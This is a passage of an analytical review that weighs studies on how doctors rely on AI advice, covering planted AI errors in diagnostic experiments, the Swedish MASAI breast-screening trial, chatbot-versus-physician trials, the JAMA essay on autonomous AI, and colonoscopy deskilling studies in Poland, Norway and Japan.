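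Following the label also made it harder to disprove. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 high-sensitivity patients untreated, too few to compare reliably with those who were treated. In the second, she would have seen about 16 high-sensitivity patients and 8 low-sensitivity patients recover after treatment, only because she had treated about twice as many high-sensitivity patients. If she counted those recoveries without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients, she would think the drug worked better for the high-sensitivity group. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it as more effective.

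The AI label can account for the gap of about 20 points in the table between the two kinds of patient, but not for the belief that the drug worked at all. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the study had no group that saw the patients without labels. The effect of the label may also have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet volunteers, in which they did not explicitly present the classification as the work of an AI. That finding also supports the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

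In the first experiment, the physicians rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, even after seeing all 60 outcomes. Those who thought it more reliable, or who had a more favourable attitude to AI in general, did not follow it measurably more. A hospital would therefore be unwise to assume that scepticism about AI protects its doctors from following wrong advice.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be reasonable when one knows nothing about the disease, and doctors are trained to follow established systems unless they have good reason not to. This is a fair defence of the physicians' first few decisions, but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing the evidence.

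### Misleading explanations

Students have less knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 111 medical students into three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main hospital placements. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group received no explanations, another received correct AI-generated explanations, and the third received misleading ones.

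The misleading explanations were similar in length and format to the correct ones and often went from true premises to a false conclusion (EndoAI, 2026). They lowered the students' accuracy, and the students who read them were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, with 23% of answers right compared with 21% in the group that had no explanations.

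Those low scores suggest that the students had little knowledge for a misleading explanation to override. If the questions had five options each, as licensing questions commonly do, a student would get 20% right by guessing. The results also don't fit well with students simply believing whatever they read, since the correct explanations should then have raised their scores a good deal. Perhaps the correct explanations were harder to turn into an answer. The trial is reasonable evidence that a plausible argument can steer a beginner towards a wrong answer, but weak evidence about more advanced students.

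Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in a study of skin disease, practising doctors' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied the AI's wrong diagnosis. Among lay people, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that the non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

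This is the clearest evidence that wrong advice doesn't always make doctors perform worse. The result may differ from Qazi's because the tasks were different. A doctor can form an impression of a rash before she reads any argument about it, while a complicated written case may leave her with several possible diagnoses and a greater need for help.

### Planted errors and ordinary practice

The systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The advice that Dratsch presented as an AI's was wrong on 30% of the test cases, and Qazi's altered advice was wrong on half. Lunit erred on 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues had picked. Sánchez concludes that the two mammography experiments establish readers' susceptibility to wrong advice but do not give a realistic estimate of the effect.

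The effect of wrong advice on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI errs. Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. If those percentages stayed the same in practice, the radiologists' overall accuracy would be roughly 18 points lower with a system that erred on 30% of cases than with a perfect system, and roughly 1.2 points lower with one that erred on 2%.

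These percentages may well be different in clinical practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes some in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system make errors. Participants who meet an error every few cases may therefore become warier than a doctor whose system has been right for months, and that doctor might accept a larger share of the system's rare mistakes. But a radiologist may also look more carefully at a real patient's images than at a test case, where a misreading harms nobody. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

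A few studies have examined errors that the AI made itself, rather than errors planted by researchers. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, three inexperienced residents diagnosed fractures in a real-life group of children with and without AI. The AI led them to abandon a right diagnosis for 1.5% of patients and to correct a wrong one for 4.1%, so the share of patients they diagnosed correctly rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. The residents must have accepted more than 1.5% of the AI's errors, because the 1.5% is a share of all patients and the AI was wrong about only some of them.

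*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. The study looked at traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots.

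Finding the equivalent figure for a conversational assistant would take a lot of work. When a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the assistant, her notes match its output, just as they do when both are right, so the error can't be identified from the record. Someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis independently for a large number of ordinary patients, most of whom the assistant had diagnosed correctly, to find the few whose doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis.

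## Does a doctor working with AI do better than the AI alone?

On written diagnostic cases, doctors using a chatbot have at best matched the chatbot working alone. In breast screening, radiologists do seem to improve on the software, because they reject many of its false alarms. If doctors add nothing to an AI system's diagnoses, their dependence on it matters less, and they have less reason to stay skilled at checking it. But most of the evidence for AI alone comes from cases that someone had already written up, so it may not apply to patients when they first arrive.

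### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest field evidence that AI can take over part of a diagnostic job comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram, and one or two radiologists then read it, depending on the score.

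Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how this worked in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. Radiologists saw the score before they started. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. They were told to recall women with the riskiest 1% of scans for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

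The researchers expected the score to bias the radiologists and wanted to use that bias to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later added the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

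| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

With AI, the programme found 76 more cancers, raised only seven more false alarms and needed 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers are an important check on this result because their number should rise if screening misses more disease. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and did. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range includes no difference, so the interval cancers don't establish the claim of fewer missed cancers in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer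 screening*. As Sánchez points out, the trial also did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

MASAI cannot show directly whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, but the interim results give some idea. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, Transpara put 490 scans in the highest-risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. If the software alone had decided and recalled all 490, it would have added 301 recalls to the group's total of 861. A few of these women may have had a cancer that surfaced later, but most of the extra recalls would probably have been false alarms.

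Radiologists added much less for women with low scores, finding only six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 scans. Letting the software clear those scans alone would have avoided about two-thirds of the group's remaining readings and missed those six of the 244 cancers that screening found. An earlier Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, reported by AuntMinnie, found that AI alone was on par with two radiologists, but two radiologists still met to review the scans that the AI flagged.

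Like MASAI, studies in other countries found higher cancer detection with AI, though these studies did not randomise women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI.

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed many more cancers when the software failed to mark them. That seems to conflict with these results, but the experiment deliberately included many of the software's mistakes, whereas MASAI included them only as often as they naturally occurred. Radiologists in MASAI may well have missed some cancers because of a low score and still found more overall.

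The trial gives little evidence about what happens after years of such work. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience, so they had learned to read mammograms before the trial began. They also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they still read without AI about half the time. A department that uses AI for every scan would not give its staff that practice. Lång and colleagues warned that good results could lead to over-reliance over time.

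### Doctors and chatbots on written cases

A doctor reading a mammogram has to decide whether to recall the woman. Working out why a patient is ill is more open-ended, and the doctor's contribution to it has been harder to find. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who helped lead several of the trials, used to tell people that a human and a computer together would do better than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this idea the fundamental theorem of informatics.

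An early test gave the theorem little support. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases based on real patients, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians may have seen good answers and rejected them, which would be under-reliance. Or they may never have seen good answers, because they asked narrow questions or left out part of the case. The scores alone can't show which happened, and the remedies differ. A doctor who rejects good advice needs a better sense of when to trust it, while one who asks poor questions needs practice asking them or a better-designed tool.

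In later trials, the gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone was much smaller. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes one about treatment decisions, such as whether to biopsy a suspicious lung mass immediately or take more images first. The researchers gave five cases to 46 doctors with a chatbot, 46 doctors with only internet searches and medical references, and the chatbot alone. The chatbot alone outscored the doctors who worked without it, and the doctors who used it did as well as the chatbot alone.

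The trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar result, in that doctors using AI did not do measurably better than the AI alone. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group using it. When doctors who had already answered saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

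These trials are good evidence that a chatbot can help a doctor, but weaker evidence that a doctor has nothing to add, partly because of how they were scored. A marking scheme that gives points for every relevant consideration may favour a system that writes long answers, even if the extra considerations would not change treatment. The trials were also too small to rule out a difference of a few points in either direction.

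### Seventy-six emergency patients

A 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues compared doctors with OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since replaced, using the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. According to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*, the doctors and the AI received the same information from the patient's arrival, including vital signs and a nurse's note. The AI diagnosed 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50–55% for the doctors. With more detailed information, the AI was right in 82% of cases and the doctors in 70–79%.

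With the early information, the AI got about 51 patients right and the better doctor about 42. With the fuller information, the AI's lead shrank to about two patients, 62 to 60. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* notes that the study compared the AI with only two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors). Another pair might have done better or worse.

The early lead is still impressive, because an emergency department knows least about a patient in the first hour. But the AI and the doctors both worked from text, whereas a doctor in the department can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, and can ask another question. The comparison also did not include doctors using the AI, so it cannot show whether they would have improved on the AI's 82%. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026)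 reasonably presents the findings as grounds for clinical testing.

### What it costs to overrule the AI

Having a person check an AI system's work can make the results less accurate. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the pattern they found. Combining people and AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but when the AI alone did better, the combined results were worse than the AI's alone.

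That last finding is relative to the AI alone. Doctors can fall slightly short of the AI and still do better with it than without it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using the AI scored on average a little below the AI alone but well above doctors working without it.

Adding a human reviewer can lower accuracy because of under-reliance. As the AI gets better, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overturn. In the hypothetical example below, a doctor reviews 1,000 answers and corrects 60% of the errors.

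| AI's accuracy | Errors | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she can overturn before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60 of 900, or 1 in 15 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 6 of 990, or 1 in 165 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 of 999, or about 1 in 1,700 |

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel made this argument to Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026). He said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that their corrections become more likely to be mistakes as the AI improves. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the AI being that accurate. The system in the emergency study was right at most 82% of the time. A doctor who caught the same 60% of its errors could wrongly overturn about one in eight of its correct answers before doing net harm.

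The table also counts all errors equally. A doctor who orders ten unnecessary blood tests and catches one heart attack the AI missed has lowered the accuracy figure but probably done some good. A doctor who overrules the AI only when she has solid evidence, such as an allergy missing from the record, may also overturn very few correct answers.

The difficulty is knowing when to overrule the AI. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a comparison of AI and physicians in virtual urgent care. In 111 of the cases where the two disagreed, at least one made an inadequate or potentially harmful recommendation. The physician's recommendation was worse in 71 of these cases and the AI's in 40. A reviewer who could always tell which was worse would have done better than either. Always siding with the AI would have meant choosing the worse recommendation 40 times,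 compared with about 55 times when picking at random.

Doctors may also resist good advice because it comes from a machine. Emanuel and his co-authors point to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Medical practice can also push doctors to accept an AI's mistakes. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancer. To overrule the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and if the tool was right, she has exposed the patient to harm. Accepting a false alarm is easier, so a doctor who rejects a chatbot's correct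 diagnosis might still go ahead with an unnecessary biopsy.

### The argument in *JAMA*

In August 2026, Emanuel published an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, and the investors and executives Vinod and Neal Khosla. They argued that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in five areas: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect such systems to be ready for some, "maybe many", clinical workflows by 2030.

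They argue in three main steps. First, AI already matches or outperforms doctors on these tasks. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internal medicine physicians on a subset. Second, once AI alone is better, human review lowers its accuracy. They base this on the meta-analysis and on the difference between 92% and 76% in the GPT-4 trial. Third, the gap will widen, because AI keeps improving while doctors who use it lose skill. They compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers.

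According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. That is consistent with MASAI, in which radiologists dismissed many high-risk scans.

Some of the authors stand to gain if regulators accept the argument. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and also invests in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company run by his son Neal. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, and stresses that the essay is opinion and contains no new research. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replied that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they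 recommend. That is a fair defence against singling this essay out, but the authors' financial interests are still a reason to check which studies they chose and how they treated the rest.

The essay is open to criticism on this point. As epocrates reports, it sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. But the GPT-4 trial, one of its main pieces of evidence that AI does worse when doctors work with it, also tested an older model. The essay also gives little weight to the finding that doctors came close to matching the AI after researchers changed how the two worked together.

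The American Medical Association disagreed. As the association released its own framework for doctors' role, its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want treatment from a language model. He said on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that medicine "is not a collection of tasks".

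That may be true of medicine as a whole, but it does not show that a doctor should review a particular task that an AI does better. A patient's preference for a human doctor also does not show which would make the right diagnosis. The association has an interest too, because it represents the people whose work is at stake. Whyte's stronger objection is that some of the studies cited were simulations and some even contradicted the paper's conclusion (凤凰网, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026, relaying WIRED).

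### What a simulated case can prove

Written cases give doctors and models the same facts, so if a model reaches the right diagnosis more often, researchers can be fairly confident that it reasoned better from those facts. The GPT-4 trial showed this for a small set of cases. Doctors who dismiss the result because no patient was present overlook a real ability of these systems.

The same feature makes written cases a poor test of what a doctor adds. In a clinic, her main advantage is information the AI doesn't have. She may know that the patient never takes his tablets, feel a lump that nobody has recorded or notice that an old diagnosis in the file is wrong. On a written case, she and the AI have identical information, so she can improve on its answer only by reasoning better.

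A reader who commented on Prasad's post pointed out that before a model solves a case, a person has collected the facts, checked them and decided what to leave out. The commenter cited a study by Hager and colleagues, based on the records of 2,400 real patients, in which models did much worse when they had to gather the information themselves. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at gathering information, but a high score on a case that a person has already prepared is little evidence of whether they are.

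Better reasoning does not always lead to better health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where staff used a decision-support system built on a language model. The system improved their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. Many primary-care patients get better whatever the clinician does, and others cannot get or do not take the recommended treatment, so a better plan may improve outcomes less than expected.

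*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which tabulates the trials comparing physicians and AI, similarly concludes that recent models can match or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that results from simulated cases do not show the models are safe or effective in real care. Emanuel accepts much of this. He told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical settings, and that such studies are hard to run because of the lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment. The cardiologist Eric Topol went further, concluding that the argument for AI over doctors "remains unproven".

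### When patients use the chatbot themselves

Even when an AI works without a doctor, somebody has to tell it what is wrong. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues examined how members of the public used chatbots to seek medical advice. Whyte cited the study against the *JAMA* essay because most people had trouble getting the advice they needed. The difficulty lay in the exchange of information between the person and the model. A model that can work out the right answer from a complete description may therefore be of little help to someone who does not know how to describe the problem.

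A woman with chest pain might not tell a chatbot that the pain spreads to her jaw, because she does not know that this can be a sign of a heart attack. The chatbot then gives a sensible answer based on the less worrying symptoms she described. Even if it lists a heart attack among several possible causes, she still has to recognise that this is the one that calls for an ambulance. Part of a doctor's skill is asking about symptoms the patient has not mentioned. Doctors who stop practising this because an AI usually supplies the diagnosis may lose their ability to gather the information the AI needs.

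Chatbots can learn to ask such questions too. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for doctors. This is the best reason to think that the difficulty Bean and colleagues found is temporary. But people playing patients have a script that includes the important symptoms and can usually answer clearly when asked about them, while a frightened or confused patient may not.

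## Do clinicians lose skill after working with AI?

Researchers have measured loss of skill mainly in colonoscopy, and their results conflict. After four Polish clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found growths in fewer patients than before. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. The Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully, and the mix of patients may also have changed. Outside colonoscopy, most of the evidence comes from clinicians' own reports about themselves.

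Colonoscopy suits this kind of study because it has a well-tested measure of performance, the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

### Fewer adenomas in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics that introduced detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others, at random. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, while doctors were getting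 used to it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

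After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the researchers got an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89), which means that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by nearly a third. The odds are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one. The detection rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. The Hospitalist reported that Budzyń and Romańczyk had not expected such a large and consistent drop.

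The growths that doctors missed seem to have been mostly the less dangerous ones. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half, so the study doesn't rule out that doctors missed more of these too.

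### What else changed at the Polish clinics

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within six weeks of the software's arrival at each clinic. The clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests that doctors doing about twice as many colonoscopies may have paid less attention to each. That is possible, but the extra examinations at least partly replaced screening examinations, which the study did not count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The researchers could not check whether examinations became quicker because they had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while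 withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this an important gap.

The patients may have changed too. People who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the clinics had seen first. In more than a third of cases, the researchers did not know why the doctor had referred the patient, and they adjusted for age only by dividing patients into under 60 and 60 or over. But the share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the ADR.

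In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised the ADR by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors had kept their skill and seen the same kinds of patients, their ADR with AI should have been around 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than their rate without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. The study does not establish whether the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find or the doctors were searching less well even with the software on.

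Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, a trial that compares the two kinds of day will exaggerate the benefit of AI. In Poland, AI seemed to raise the adenoma detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Zhou replies that supporting this idea would require checking in each trial whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI. The same question arises for the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which radiologists switched between reading with and without AI.

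The fall also varied by clinic. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 percentage points, while the two that started at about 22% dropped much less. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Shazia Siddique takes the study to show that some of the highest performers can get worse. But a rate based on about 200 patients is partly luck, and an unusually high one will tend to come down even if nothing changes. This can explain why some clinics fell more than others, but it is a poor explanation for the overall fall, because nobody chose the clinics for their high starting rates.

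Five female doctors, who did just over a quarter of the examinations without AI in the second period, accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's ADR fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so something particular to these five doctors or their clinics may have contributed.

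### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000.

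The researchers calculated the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, whether or not it is an adenoma. The doctor estimates its size by comparing it with an instrument, so the measure does not require a laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
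|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but had no significant effect on the experienced ones. After it was turned off, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

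The inexperienced group's final rate of 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations, rather than learning from the software. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so doctors with higher detection rates counted for more. If each of the seven doctors had kept their own final rate but done the same share of the examinations as in the first phase, the group's rate would have been about 30%. The odds ratio is so close to 1 because it accounts for which doctor did each examination.

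The inexperienced group's patients also changed. Those with inflammatory bowel disease, who seldom had polyps of this size, fell from 25.8% to 15.1% of the total, and the median age rose from 56 to 61. Both changes should have made polyps easier to find. The odds ratio of 1.03 does not adjust for them, so these doctors may have done slightly worse than before on comparable patients.

Among the experienced doctors, three had a lower rate after they began working with AI than before, and three had a higher one. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Each doctor performed so few examinations that changes of this size are weak evidence about any individual.

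### What the Norwegian intervals leave open

Finding no significant change does not rule out a real one. The experienced doctors started at 28.3%, and the confidence interval for their final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so they could have lost five percentage points, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors started at 31.9%, and their interval runs from about 27% to 39%, so they may have lost five points or gained almost seven.

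The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies just outside the interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors, but the Polish estimate is uncertain too. By a rough calculation from the two intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time if AI had the same true effect in both countries. The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pedersen and colleagues say their result is evidence against AI eroding skill, at least in less experienced doctors. It is good evidence against a very large loss of skill, but not against a modest one.

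Practice could also have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. Their examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, long enough for a beginner to improve and offset any decline caused by the software. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, although they found no significant link between elapsed time and polyp detection. They also cite an earlier study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies.

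### Three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) observed doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The centre had installed AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors continued to work both with and without it. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

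The study tracked performance with a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often, so a lasting decline would show as a downward trend. Doctors whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced kept improving in the examinations they did without it. Those below 25% showed no significant change.

A three-year study is a much better test of lasting harm than a three-month one. But doctors may improve over that time for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI. So it cannot show whether, without the software, the better doctors would have improved more or the weaker ones would have improved at all.

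*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. It also noted that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. It contrasted the result with a decline in Poland that it described as greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

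*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, disputes the reassuring interpretation. It cites the study's supplementary data, in which doctors working without AI found more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, more adenomas with severely abnormal cells, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the ADR could hold steady even as doctors find fewer of the dangerous growths.

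There are reasons to doubt that explanation. Okumura and colleagues matched patients on recorded characteristics but did not assign them to rooms at random. An invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so doctors are unlikely to have missed half of the cancers because of a box elsewhere on the screen. It seems more likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. Randomised trials also found the opposite pattern. In 22 trials with more than 19,000 patients, which Zhou summarises, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients when they used AI and 11.5% when they did not.

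Even so, the letter points to a weakness in the Japanese study. If sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, doctors would have found more adenomas there regardless of their skill. If that imbalance grew over the three years, it could have hidden a decline in skill.

### Why the results may differ

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as a detection | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
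| When doctors worked without AI | On alternate days, at random | After giving AI up | In rooms without it |
| Time covered | Six months | Over three years, in three phases | Three years |
| Detection without AI | Fell | No significant change | Rose or stayed level |

The Polish and Norwegian results could differ in large part because the researchers counted different things. A doctor who starts to overlook adenomas of 2 or 3 mm will have a lower ADR, but the Norwegian measure will not change. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. If it is right, the decline would matter less to patients, because such small growths seldom become cancer.

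Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors had stopped, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Japanese result counts against this explanation, since doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI, for much longer, and showed no measurable decline.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have taken little notice of the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Doctors who ignore the software are unlikely to become reliant on it, which could explain why experienced doctors in Norway showed no clear loss of skill even if some in Poland did.

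### Lost ability or less effort

Suppose a doctor misses an adenoma that she would have found a year ago. If this is deskilling in the strict sense, she has lost the ability to find it and would miss it however carefully she looked. But she may still have the ability and have missed it because she pulled the camera back too quickly or inspected the folds of the bowel less thoroughly than she used to.

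Whether a doctor has lost the ability or become careless, the patient is equally badly off and the ADR is the same, but the remedies differ. A doctor who has lost the ability needs retraining, which takes time, while a careless one may need only a reminder or a minimum examination time. A clinic that loses its software for a week can cope with carelessness much more easily than with lost ability.

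The Polish researchers do not claim to know which happened. Romańczyk told the Polish Press Agency that doctors might see less without AI or might perform the examination differently, Science in Poland reports. According to Brumfiel (2025), he believes the drop is real and also thinks the software helps him do better colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is mainly about effort. They suggest that people who get used to such systems become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without them. The work they cite for this is about education rather than medicine.

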